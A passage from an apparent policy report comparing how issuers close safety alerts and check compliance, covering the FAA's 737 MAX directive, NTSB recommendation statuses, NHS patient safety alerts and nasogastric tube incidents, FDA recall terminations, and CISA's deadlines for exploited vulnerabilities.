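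According to the FAA's figures, the work cost up to $11,610 per aircraft, excluding the readiness flight, and most of that was for the wiring. Installing the new flight control software took one hour and cost $85, the same as revising the manual in 2018, but operators first had to wait for Boeing to write the software and for regulators to satisfy themselves that it worked.

Engineers and pilots tested the new design once, for the whole type, using analysis, simulators and test flights. The FAA also set up a panel of experts from NASA, the US Air Force and elsewhere, including FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification. The FAA reports that it and Boeing resolved every point the panel wanted settled before the aircraft returned to service. Each operator then had to show that its own aircraft had the right software and working sensors. Both checks were necessary because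 installing a bad design correctly would repeat the result of November 2018, and an aircraft that still has the old software gets no benefit from a good design.

The first kind may not have been fully independent. The Senate Commerce Committee's investigators found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which the 2018 estimate had got wrong. The finding doesn't show that the new design is unsafe, especially since the new MCAS requires less of pilots. But a company that helps run an effectiveness check may pass it partly for that reason.

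Some critics wanted more than the FAA required. Families of those killed on flight 302, and the British pilots' union, argued that MCAS should use at least three angle readings, because with only two a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which. The FAA answered that the computer doesn't need to identify the wrong reading, because the aircraft can fly and land safely with MCAS switched off. Others asked the FAA to ban the aircraft permanently. It replied that it had no factual basis for doing so once operators had made the required changes.

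The directive covered only 72 aircraft on the US register. International rules require the FAA to send its directives on American-built aircraft to the aviation authorities of other countries, which must then take "appropriate action". The FAA expected them to adopt similar requirements. This arrangement is useful for hazards that cross borders because the country that knows the design best issues the warning, and each operator answers to its own regulator. However, an operator's safety can depend heavily on a foreign agency's judgment about the right repair.

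### Recommendations and their labels

The NTSB sends its recommendations to whoever is best placed to act on them, which may be a government agency, a manufacturer, an airline or a trade union. It has issued more than 15,800 since 1967. Recipients do not have to comply, but the U.S. Code requires the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to give the Board a formal written response within 90 days. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must provide a timetable for anything it will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses.

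That law binds only the secretary. The Board asks everyone else to reply within 90 days too, or within 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year until it closes the recommendation. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* defines "open" as meaning that the recipient has not yet satisfied the recommendation's intent.

The Board assigns a status to every recommendation, and its members must approve the staff's evaluation of a reply. The main labels, defined in NTSB's *Status Explanation*, are:

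| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | The Board has issued the recommendation and is waiting for a reply |
| Open, Response Received | A reply has arrived, but the members have not approved an evaluation |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the Board asked |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board is still trying |
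| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient's reply indicates that it has done what the Board asked |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and the Board sees no point in further argument, or the recipient took too long |
| Closed, Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the Board that the action was unhelpful, already in place or somebody else's job |
| Closed, No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation |
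| Closed, Superseded | A newer recommendation includes what matters in the old one |

Other labels cover recipients that found an acceptable alternative, did more than the Board asked, or never replied. "Reconsidered" is the most useful label for an alert system to copy, because it covers honest answers such as "we already do this" and "you have the wrong company", and recipients can't assign it to themselves.

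Unlike the older British labels, these show whether "closed" means that the repair was finished or that it was refused. "Closed, Unacceptable Action" is unusually frank for a public government database, since it effectively means that the hazard is probably still there and the agency has stopped asking for a fix.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, updated in August 2026, reports that the Board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and nine as unacceptable. The Board issued 131 new ones, 14 of them urgent. These figures don't show how many recommendations remain open or for how long. Subtracting closures from new recommendations doesn't give the change in the backlog either, because the Board counts a new recommendation once, however many recipients it has, but counts closures separately for each recipient. The Board says closure usually takes several years.

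### Closed on the strength of a message

A label of "acceptable" still depends mostly on what the recipient reports. In September 2022, a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Part of the mechanism that controls the tail had come apart in flight because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB also found that some operators' aircraft had moisture seals that the design did not allow and that could make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly.

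The Board closed three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, on April 15, 2026. In response to two of them, the company had rewritten its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they take the mechanism apart. In response to the third, it had told all operators that the seals were not approved and asked them to get in touch if they found any.

The manufacturer did what the Board had asked, and an NTSB recommendation can't achieve much more with a company that no longer owns the aircraft. The recommendation's closed status shows that the company sent the message, but not how many operators looked for the seals, how many found them or how many are still flying with them. Recommendations to the FAA and its Canadian counterpart may have filled some of that gap, since a regulator can order an inspection of each aircraft.

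### Seven years of low-airspeed warnings

The NTSB's recommendations to the FAA about low airspeed show how long a hazard can last while agencies correspond about it. In October 2002 a small charter aircraft crashed in Minnesota after its crew let it get too slow, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven others. In 2003, in recommendations A-03-53 and A-03-54, the NTSB asked the FAA to convene a panel to study whether low-airspeed warning systems were feasible for commercial aircraft, and to require them if the panel found that they were.

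The FAA had not imposed such a requirement by February 12, 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Again, the crew had failed to notice that the aircraft was slowing down. When the stall warning came, the captain pulled the nose up and made things worse. An earlier alert might have given him time to add power calmly, but this is uncertain because he responded wrongly to the warning he did get.

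The NTSB changed the labels in its accident report the following year. The report's section *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report* records that A-03-53 and A-03-54 became "Closed, Unacceptable Action/Superseded". At least four other recommendations, from 2005 and 2007, also received unacceptable labels. Some of this is hindsight, because investigators with thousands of recommendations on file can nearly always find a few that would have helped in the latest accident, and nobody writes a report about the ignored ones that turned out not to matter. But the Board had identified this hazard after an earlier fatal crash and was still asking about it when the next one happened.

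Marking a recommendation "superseded" can make a hazard look newer than it is. When the Board replaced the two old recommendations with A-10-12, the hazard remained, but its entry in the database became seven years newer. The eight closures the Board announced in July 2019 also included a railway recommendation from 2004 (NTSB, 2019). It was closed because a newer recommendation had replaced it, and the newer one was still open. Measuring how long hazards have gone unfixed by the age of open entries therefore gives too low a figure. An issuer can avoid this by carrying the original date forward whenever it rewrites an alert.

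In August 2010, Congress responded to the Colgan crash with a law that requires the secretary of transportation to report to Congress and the NTSB every year. The report must list the Board's airline recommendations that the department refused in the past year and those it has agreed to adopt but not finished, with an explanation for each missed deadline. The department can still refuse any recommendation. Since 2024, the Board has also had to publish each recommendation and response online free of charge.

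## Health care: patient safety alerts and product recalls

English hospitals decide for themselves when they have completed the actions required by a national safety alert. An executive has to approve the entry that records completion, but nobody from outside has to inspect the work first. In an American product recall, the manufacturer does the work and reports on it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides when the recall is over, much as the NTSB decides when to close a recommendation.

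Both rules have had serious problems. In England, misplaced feeding tubes continued to injure patients after five national alerts. The FDA takes about a year on average to end a recall after the manufacturer believes its work is finished.

### How a hospital closes an alert

The Central Alerting System (CAS) is a web-based service that sends safety warnings to health and social care providers in England. It began in September 2008 and replaced three older channels, according to RDaSH, an NHS health care provider. Since November 2019 its most serious messages have been National Patient Safety Alerts.

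Only an accredited body may issue a National Patient Safety Alert. NHS England's *Introducing National Patient Safety Alerts* listed seven accreditations in July 2026. The accredited bodies include NHS England's own patient safety team, the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), the UK Health Security Agency, and the teams that deal with medicine shortages and hospital buildings.

NHS England's *Credentialing Criteria* (2020) and MHRA's *Safety communications concerning medicines, medical devices and other healthcare products* set out most of what makes an alert valid:

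- The hazard is more likely than not to cause at least one potentially avoidable death or disability in England within a year.
- The alert explains the risk briefly and clearly.
- The actions are specific, need senior coordination, and have a deadline.
- The issuer has assessed whether the actions are feasible, effective and worth their cost, and whether they could do harm of their own.

The first condition is a forecast, so an issuer can send an alert before anyone dies. The last condition is worth copying because a required action can also hurt people. For example, a hospital that throws out a suspect batch of a drug may have none left for the patients who need it.

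When an alert arrives, the hospital's CAS officer must quickly pass it to a designated executive and to the senior leader who will coordinate the work. Each alert is labelled "straightforward" or "complex". For a straightforward alert, the chief pharmacist might remove a batch of a drug from every shelf in the organisation. A complex alert needs work from several departments or professions, so the executive must name a senior clinician to lead it.

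The Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises the NHS on medicines, says the hospital should acknowledge the alert and assess whether it applies. The Central Alerting System (CAS) officer then records the hospital's progress in the system. The officer may record "action completed" only after the hospital has carried out every action and the executive has authorised the entry. NHS Somerset's *Management of National Patient Safety Alerts* (2023) makes the executive responsible for overseeing the systems that ensure these conditions are met.

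This is still self-declared closure, but a senior executive signs it. The signature is useful because an executive who has to answer for an entry will probably ask for evidence, and can order departments to cooperate if evidence is missing. However, the executive will mostly see what the staff who did the work choose to provide.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health providers in England, should provide the outside check. NHS England says CQC inspections will focus on how providers have implemented these alerts, and that the CQC may take regulatory action against those that haven't. An inspector could pick an alert the hospital has recorded as complete, ask for the evidence, and then check the wards. But this happens after closure, and only for the alerts the inspector picks.

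What the public can see is less clear. NHS England planned to publish monthly data, starting by April 2014, on trusts that failed to confirm compliance in time, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New patient safety alerting system*. Its partner body, NHS Improvement, was still publishing compliance data in 2019. NHS England's current guide to the alerts doesn't mention a public list of overdue alerts.

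### Counting overdue alerts

Most of the early figures on overdue alerts come from Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), a charity that obtained them through freedom of information requests. In its first count, in February 2010, AvMA found 2,124 instances in which a trust had missed the deadline for an alert and still not complied. Clinical Services Journal's *Trusts fail to act on safety alerts* reported that over 300 trusts, about three-quarters of those in England, had at least one overdue alert.

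Some hospital trusts have been very late in acting on patient safety alerts. Trusts had until March 31, 2008 to act on an alert about injectable medicines, but 67 had still not done so in June 2010, according to The Independent's *Patients put at greater risk as hospital trusts ignore safety alerts*.

The total then fell quickly. It was 1,242 in AvMA's next count in August 2010, according to the BBC's *Warning of missed patient safety alerts in NHS*, and 654 in February 2011, according to Channel 4 News (2011). MSHB Legal's *Lack of action over NHS trusts who ignore patient safety alerts* gives 455 for August 2011 and 141 for January 2014.

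Publicity probably contributed to the 93% drop over four years, but AvMA's *Patient safety alerts* points out that the number of alerts published had also fallen. The counts also measure entries in a database rather than work on the wards, so a trust could leave the list by recording that it had finished the work, even if it hadn't. The CQC welcomed the change as an improvement in trusts "reporting compliance".

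The records also contained errors in the other direction. In The Independent's *Revealed*, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire said it had complied with four of the six alerts listed as overdue. Another trust said it had accepted the risk and managed it for years with its own extra safety measures. That may have been a good answer or an excuse, but a count of overdue alerts does not distinguish it from a failure to respond.

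Officials can use a list of overdue alerts to decide which hospitals to telephone, but the list is a poor measure of how safe those hospitals are.

The Commission did not always use the list even for that. Southend's hospital trust had seven overdue alerts at the end of January 2014. AvMA complains in *Implementation, Monitoring and Regulation of Patient Safety Alerts* (2015) that the Commission knew about long-overdue alerts there and still gave the trust a clean report on safety, based on an inspection the previous October. In 2020 the charity claimed in *NHS is ‘losing its memory’ warns our new report* that inspectors no longer appeared to check whether hospitals had introduced the safeguards from alerts or kept them in place. AvMA campaigns for patients and is not neutral, but the Southend case is specific enough to take seriously.

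### What hospitals did with the alerts

In December 2018 the Commission published *Opening the door to change*, a review of 18 hospital trusts. The health secretary had asked for it because hospitals kept having Never Events, serious incidents that the NHS considers wholly preventable if staff follow national guidance. There were 468 provisional cases in the year to March 2018, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Opening the door to change*.

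MDDUS's *NHS staff struggle with volume of safety guidance* (2018) reports that staff tried to follow the guidance but had too much of it and too little time. The Commission wrote that staff could come to see an alert as "just one more thing to do" and deal with it mechanically.

NHS England's account of the review describes how this affected the way organisations closed alerts. Some circulated alerts to make staff aware of them but didn't take the actions the alerts set out. Some left junior employees to record that the work was complete. Others passed an alert to many local teams, which duplicated each other's work while nobody made the most effective organisation-wide changes. For instance, if an alert concerned a confusing type of syringe, 40 wards might each put up a poster without anyone telling the purchasing department to stop buying the syringe.

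All three habits produce a record that looks complete. A CAS officer with a confirmation from each of 40 wards would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The executive's signature and the single coordinator, both introduced after the review, are sensible responses to these problems.

### Five alerts about one tube

A nasogastric tube carries food or medicine through the nose into the stomach. If it goes into a lung by mistake, feeding the patient through it can be fatal. Staff check the tube's position by drawing up fluid and testing its acidity with a paper strip. If they can't get any fluid, or it isn't acidic enough, they should order an X-ray.

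The National Patient Safety Agency issued an alert about misplaced nasogastric tubes in 2005, and three more alerts followed between 2011 and 2013. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Nasogastric tube misplacement*, trusts still reported 95 incidents between September 2011 and March 2016. The fifth alert, in 2016, came with material to help trust boards assess whether their organisations had implemented the earlier alerts and made them part of normal practice, an acknowledgement that trusts might have closed them without doing so.

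In December 2018, Fabian, a 26-year-old man, was in critical care after a cycling accident. Staff tested his feeding tube with a strip and concluded that it was in his stomach when it was in his lungs. About 1,450 ml of liquid feed entered his lungs before anyone stopped it. He survived and went home in January. The national investigator of health care safety, then called HSIB and now HSSIB, used his case to examine why these incidents kept happening.

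HSSIB's *Placement of nasogastric tubes* found that the hospital was using several types of testing strip, including some without the certification that national guidance required. After the incident, the trust searched its clinical areas for more of the uncertified strips. An outside inspector could have made the same search years earlier, which would have been a good test of whether the trust had carried out that part of the guidance.

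Certified strips come with different colour scales, so removing the wrong strips would not have solved the problem. A nurse who compares one maker's strip with another maker's box can misread the result. The light was also poor where staff read Fabian's strip. Hospitals had trained some employees and relied on them to train others, so some were teaching an incorrect method. Doctors X-rayed Fabian's chest when he got worse but missed the misplaced tube because they weren't looking for it. Staff elsewhere told investigators that they knew about the guidance but that it was too long to read.

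Most importantly, the investigators found that nothing physically stops anyone from feeding a patient through a tube that is in the lung. Each alert relied on staff taking more care with an error-prone test. A hospital could do everything required and still have the hazard, as could an airline that complied fully with the 2018 directive on the 737 MAX. The investigators later recommended that the NHS remove events without strong barriers from the list of Never Events. In its reply to HSSIB's *Never events*, the NHS agreed that some barriers were weaker than it had thought, and it began a review.

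Patient Safety Learning's *Placement of nasogastric tubes* (2020) reports 14 more incidents between April and September 2020, an annual rate of 28, compared with about 21 in the earlier period. The numbers are too small to show that things had got worse, especially as the pandemic made the tubes harder to insert and check. There might have been many more incidents without the alerts, but these figures show no sign that the hazard was going away.

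A single hospital would have struggled to notice this. The NHS buys about 968,000 of these tubes a year, so 21 incidents a year is roughly one for every 46,000 tubes. A hospital that used 5,000 a year would expect an incident about once in nine years. It could stop checking strips, have no incidents for several years and believe that its procedures worked. No one can judge whether an alert about a rare failure was effective until someone collects results from every addressee.

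HSIB made five recommendations. One asked Health Education England to coordinate a national training programme for placing the tubes and testing the strips. In April 2023 that agency merged into NHS England. HSSIB records that the investigators then closed the response because of the merger and said that the new investigations body might explore the subject further. The merger did not affect the hazard, so the issuer of an alert should transfer any open action to whoever takes over the addressee's work. This matters in any industry where companies buy each other.

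### Too many alerts

Before 2019, national bodies each used their own formats for the alerts, messages and notices they sent to hospitals. Hospitals complained that the critical ones didn't stand out and that the required actions weren't always clear. An alert that required hospitals to call patients back for review could look much like a routine drug batch recall, so hospitals risked treating it as one.

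Each issuer had an understandable reason to keep sending notices, because warning hospitals about a minor hazard protected it from blame if something went wrong. The hospitals had to spend time reading the warnings. Nobody was responsible for the total number of notices, so the NHS set up a committee to control who could issue the most serious alerts and when.

To be accredited, an issuer must show that it has a system for deciding which hazards deserve an alert. The system must specify who can escalate an issue, how staff record that decision, and how they check a proposed alert against the common threshold. According to NHS England's *National Patient Safety Alert Committee (NaPSAC)* (2020), committee members discussed wording for the threshold that would exclude harm that happened only once in ten years and alerts with only a slight chance of preventing harm.

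NHS England's *Official Minutes NaPSAC 26 Nov 2020* (2021) reports an early "dramatic drop" in non-critical alerts, even from bodies still working towards accreditation. The minutes also describe the actions in the new alerts as much clearer and some of the old alerts as confusing. But this is the committee's opinion of its own reform, and a fall in the number of alerts doesn't show that hospitals handled the remaining ones better. The counts of overdue alerts, the Commission's review and Fabian's injury all predate the new alerts, so they can't show whether handling improved either.

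Some messages have also moved to e-mail, which the MHRA now uses for drug recalls that fall short of the threshold, according to ELFT's *Managing Safety Alerts Procedure* (2022), a London trust's instructions to its staff. The Specialist Pharmacy Service tells organisations to acknowledge and assess every kind of medication notice they receive, and there are still many kinds. The medicine supply teams removed one kind in February 2022 by abolishing their separate Supply Disruption Alerts, and they now issue a National Patient Safety Alert if a shortage is dangerous enough, according to HCPA, an association of care providers.

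The reform has also taken much longer than planned. The committee wanted to accredit every issuer within a year. In July 2026 NHS England's guide still said that other bodies were working towards accreditation, and that hospitals had to act on those bodies' older types of alert in the meantime.

A hazard that seriously injures one person every few years may never meet a high threshold for an alert. In 2020 the charity AvMA worried that the number of alerts would keep falling while reports of preventable harm rose. More reports may only mean that staff had become better at reporting, but AvMA's other concern, about archived alerts, is harder to dismiss. A hospital that completed the actions required by an alert in 2012 has since changed staff and suppliers, and perhaps buildings, and may have lost the safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

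In response to this problem, NHS England's clinicians reviewed the alerts that it and its predecessors had issued up to November 2019. They extracted what *Our National Patient Safety Alerts* calls "enduring standards", which hospitals can use to confirm that the safeguards are still in place. These seem less strict than INPO's lasting standards for nuclear plants, since NHS England describes its guidance as an aid.

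### American recalls

In a recall, a company removes a defective product or corrects it where it is. The FDA's rules, in *21 CFR Part 7*, treat recalls as voluntary and mostly offer companies guidance. A recall begins with a strategy that sets out how far down the supply chain the recall will go, whether the public needs a warning, and how many customers the company will check on afterwards. The company then notifies its customers, who should follow the instructions at once and pass them on to anyone they have supplied. The company should give customers an easy way to reply and follow up with those who don't.

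When a company starts a recall itself, it writes the recall strategy. The FDA can recommend changes, but *Medical Device Recalls* (GAO, 2025) reports that, according to FDA officials, the agency can't require the company to adopt them. The FDA can order a medical device recall, but it has done so only four times since 1990, with none since 1992. Companies recalled devices 3,934 times in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, always voluntarily, so the threat of an order seems to be enough to get a recall started.

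During a recall, the FDA asks the company for a progress report, generally every two to four weeks. According to eCFR's *Recall status reports*, the report should include how many customers the company has notified, how many have and haven't replied, and how many products the company has accounted for. The FDA can also ask which customers haven't replied. These questions would be useful for any issuer of alerts because a company has to keep a list of customers and their replies to answer them.

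The FDA calls the checks on customers "effectiveness checks", but the company only has to verify that customers received the notice and acted on it, not that the hazard is gone.

One recall of a silicone breathing tube shows the difference between checking that hospitals followed instructions and checking that the instructions worked. In 2022, after reports that the tube could block a patient's airway, the manufacturer sent customers new instructions on what to do if this happened. A check could have found that every hospital had received and followed them. Between March 2020 and May 2024, the manufacturer received 77 complaints, some of them about brain injuries and deaths. In July 2024, it told customers to stop using the tubes.

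### Checking 500 customers

Part 7 has five levels of effectiveness check:

| Level | Share of customers to contact | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 500 |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, decided case by case | 51 to 499 |
| C | 10% | 50 |
| D | 2% | 10 |
| E | None | 0 |

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a faulty pump to 500 hospitals, and 25 of them have done nothing about the recall notice. At level A, the company contacts all 500. If they all answer honestly, it will find the 25 and can follow up with each one.

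At level D, the company contacts ten hospitals. If it chooses them at random, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will have acted on the notice. The company could then truthfully report a perfect result while 25 hospitals went on using the pump. Even if it found one of the 25, it would learn that some hospitals had missed the notice, but not which other 24.

A sample can therefore show whether a notice is working in general, but closing an alert for each customer requires checking every one. Level D may be fine for a device with the wrong expiry date on the box, but it would be a poor choice for a pump that could kill someone. There is also little reason to sample when an alert has only 40 addressees, since someone can telephone them all in a day or two.

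Part 7 sets the share of customers to contact but not how the company should select them. A company that called its ten most reliable customers would still have contacted 2%. The FDA can guard against this with its own audit checks, in which its staff or a contractor phone, e-mail or visit customers to find out whether they received and followed the notice.

### When the FDA ends a recall

A company that thinks it has finished a recall asks the FDA to terminate it. The company has to state that the recall was effective, attach its latest progress report and explain what happened to the products. FDA staff then change the recall's status from "ongoing" to "completed" based on the company's statement. The status becomes "terminated" only when the FDA itself decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the product has been removed or corrected.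 For class I recalls, which involve the most dangerous products, specialists in the FDA's device centre have to agree to the termination.

The two labels are very useful because they show anyone who looks up a recall whether the company has declared it finished or the regulator has accepted that it is. An English hospital's "action completed" status records only the hospital's own claim.

The word "reasonable" leaves room for inconsistent decisions. GAO's *Medical Devices*, a 2011 audit, examined the FDA's files on 53 class I recalls, 40% of those that companies had begun between 2005 and 2009. It found that the FDA had no specific criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Officials reviewing similar situations sometimes reached opposite conclusions about whether a recall had been effective, so a company's chance of closing a recall could depend on which official reviewed it.

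GAO found that companies often failed to correct or remove every recalled device, partly because they couldn't locate some of the devices or their users. If the FDA required them to recover every device, many recalls would never close. An issuer can instead specify how much effort it requires, for example a reply from each customer or three recorded attempts to get one. GAO recommended that the FDA set clearer criteria and document its basis for each termination, and the agency has since done so.

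By 2025 the main problem was delay. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of the company's request, but it missed that target in 74% of the terminated cases GAO studied. For class I recalls, the average wait was 263 working days, and one took 882. Staff told GAO that termination was on the "back burner" and that they often skipped progress reports and in-person audit checks because they had to concentrate on the most dangerous recalls and the early stages of each case. Companies therefore wait for an independent decision that the FDA sometimes makes with little independent evidence.

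Delays in closing recalls can hurt patients as well as companies. One group told GAO that patients may avoid a device with an open recall and choose a less helpful treatment, even after the manufacturer has fixed the fault. The FDA had begun hiring three more recall staff and had contracted for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it from filling the posts, and it also cancelled the contract.

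## Cybersecurity: federal deadlines for exploited vulnerabilities

When attackers start using a software flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can set a deadline for every federal civilian agency to fix it or disconnect the affected system. Tools on the agencies' networks then scan for the flaw and report whether it is still there. An English hospital can close a safety alert on an executive's signature, but if a federal agency claims to have fixed a flaw, a scan can show that it hasn't.

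Agencies are still often late. The best outside estimate implies that they miss more than a third of their deadlines.

### Three tests for a listing

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers have used. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must pass three tests to get onto it:

1. It has a CVE identifier, a unique number in a shared register of publicly known flaws.
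2. There is reliable evidence that attackers have used it on real systems, or tried to.
3. There is a clear remedy, usually an update from the vendor.

A failed attack counts as exploitation, even if its target was a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. Researchers' demonstrations and scans of the internet for vulnerable machines don't count.

The second test keeps the list short. According to the guidance published with CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, the national database held more than 160,000 flaws and attackers had used fewer than 4% of them. The NHS tries to avoid sending too many alerts by forecasting harm, while CISA waits until attackers have used a flaw. The drawback is that someone has to be attacked first. Attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, so an agency's deadline often starts after the attacks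 have begun.

### Fix it or disconnect it

A binding operational directive is an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, can give to federal civilian agencies. BOD 22-01, issued on November 3, 2021, required them to fix every flaw in the catalogue by the due date in its entry. The default was two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021. CISA soon began giving agencies three weeks for most entries and one week for some urgent ones, as Edwards (2024) found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a report for the security ratings company Bitsight.

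An agency that couldn't install the fix in time had to take the system off its network or isolate it, and CISA gave no waivers. An agency could therefore always comply, just as an airline can by parking an aircraft. The directive also covered systems that contractors ran for an agency, and the agency had to keep an inventory of these systems and get status updates from the contractors. A similar rule for AI would have made Anthropic responsible for the test environments that Irregular built.

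CISA (2021) urged private companies and state and local governments to fix the listed flaws too, but the directive didn't bind them. Federal agencies had to report their status but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. They still had some reason to comply, because CISA had to send a yearly status report to the White House budget office, which helps set their budgets.

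### The 2026 replacement

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which revoked BOD 22-01, as ExecutiveGov reported. The catalogue remains in use, but a listing is now one of four factors that set the deadline. *BOD 26-04* (2026) also requires agencies to consider whether the public can reach the system over the internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attacker gets total or partial control. The table rearranges the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

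| Publicly exposed | Attack can be automated | Attacker gets total control | Deadline if listed | Deadline if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 60 days |
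| No | Yes | No | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | No | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Agencies must therefore fix a listed flaw within three days if at least two of the three conditions hold, and within 14 days otherwise. An agency can get more time by taking a system off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. This gives agencies a good incentive to use a temporary safeguard that reduces the danger immediately.

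The check for intruders is probably the most useful addition, because an update keeps new attackers out but doesn't remove one who is already inside. In its guidance, CISA tells agencies to save evidence that would be lost when a machine is switched off, and to write up their findings within 72 hours of the listing. The log search in the invented sandbox alert had the same purpose.

Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The firm also points out gaps in the guidance, including what to do when no patch exists or when attackers are using a flaw that CISA hasn't listed yet. Some private companies will have to follow similar rules, which FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making mandatory by the same date.

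### One flaw, from listing to dashboard

On April 24, 2024, Cisco's researchers reported that a group of spies was using a flaw in the company's firewall software, CVE-2024-20359. According to Tenable, a security company, CISA listed the flaw the same day and gave agencies seven days to fix it, which made the deadline May 1.

New entries go automatically to a federal dashboard, which collects data from tools and sensors on agencies' networks. The dashboard can then flag systems where those tools detect the flaw, so no one at the agency has to enter it by hand. After an agency installed the update, its tools would check the firewall again and find a safe version, and the flag would presumably clear. CISA also scans agencies' systems from outside, but those scans can't detect flaws visible only from inside a network.

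An entry stays in CISA's catalogue even after every agency has fixed the flaw. CISA removes an entry only if the vendor's update does more damage than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has fixed that problem. If an agency reinstalls an old version of the software two years later, its tools should flag the same entry again. The alert therefore closes separately for each machine and can reopen without anyone deciding that it should, whereas in the sandbox case the issuer had to reopen it.

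But the dashboard shows only the data agencies send it. MeriTalk found that 55% of agencies used automated reporting by June 2023, above the official target of 50%, while the rest filed reports another way. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) adds that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans them. The new directive requires agencies to allow the scans and to confirm every quarter which of their addresses and domain names are publicly exposed. Because no tool can check forgotten servers, agencies must also keep identifying systems that outsiders can reach.

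### How often agencies meet the deadlines

CISA's own figures don't include an on-time rate. In 2023, CISA official Eric Goldstein said agencies had fixed more than 12 million findings in two years and that the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%, according to The Record. Each finding is one instance of a flaw, so a single update to an agency's laptops could count as thousands of fixes.

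Before the catalogue existed, agencies fixed 52% of the relevant scan findings on time in the 2018 fiscal year and 59% in 2019, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019). MeriTalk reported that the department had meanwhile lowered its goal from 80% to 70%. These rates are a poor baseline for the catalogue because the findings included flaws that attackers weren't known to be using, and the deadlines were different.

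Edwards used Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations around the world. In 2023, 35% of them had at least one listed flaw that was visible from the internet. Half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. Organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline, although the deadline didn't apply to most of them. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to meet it. If the others managed about 40%, the agencies' rate was around 65%. (Bitsight gave 56% in its own announcement, which would make the agencies' rate about 62%.)

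The gap between 175 and 621 days isn't all due to the catalogue. Listed flaws have a known remedy and are under attack, so many would have attracted attention without CISA. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* quotes Bitsight's finding that organisations fixed the median critical flaw 2.6 times faster when CISA had listed it, but that listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Bitsight could detect only about 20% of the catalogue because it scans from outside.

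The comparison between agencies and other organisations has similar problems. Before their first patching directive in 2015, agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix flaws, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). By 2023 they had been under such directives for eight years and also had CISA's tools and help. The binding deadline probably explains some of the difference, but Bitsight's data can't show how much.

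Organisations with no legal deadline can also get faster at repairing flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that among critical infrastructure companies that had signed up for CISA's scanning service, repair times for listed flaws fell over two years, by 50% for critical flaws and 25% for high-severity ones. These companies volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average. But the scans also identified which of their own machines had the flaw, and a company is more likely to act on that than on a general warning.

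More recent figures are worse. According to Tenable, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, while the number they had to patch rose by nearly 50% in 2025. A company with the same staff and 50% more flaws to fix will fall behind even if it takes every listing seriously.

One federal agency missed the deadline for fixing a listed flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, a tool for building web applications, by more than three months, and attackers used the flaw to break in, The Register reported. CISA disclosed the case without naming the agency.

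### Emergency directives and how they end

CISA issues emergency directives for threats that can't wait for the normal process, and by law it must keep them in force for as short a time as possible. In January 2026 it retired ten directives issued between 2019 and 2024, the most it had retired at once. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) reports CISA's view that the directives had achieved their purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA closed them because agencies had completed the required actions or because BOD 22-01 now covered those actions.

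The oldest had been open for at least six years, which does not seem to be the shortest time possible. Moving old requirements into a permanent directive is still sensible, because the issuer can then retire an emergency order without losing track of the flaw. But the permanent directive may change too. CISA revoked BOD 22-01 five months after citing it as a reason to close these orders. Its replacement kept deadlines for listed flaws, so agencies still have to fix them. However, an issuer that closes an alert because another rule covers it needs to check again whenever that rule changes.

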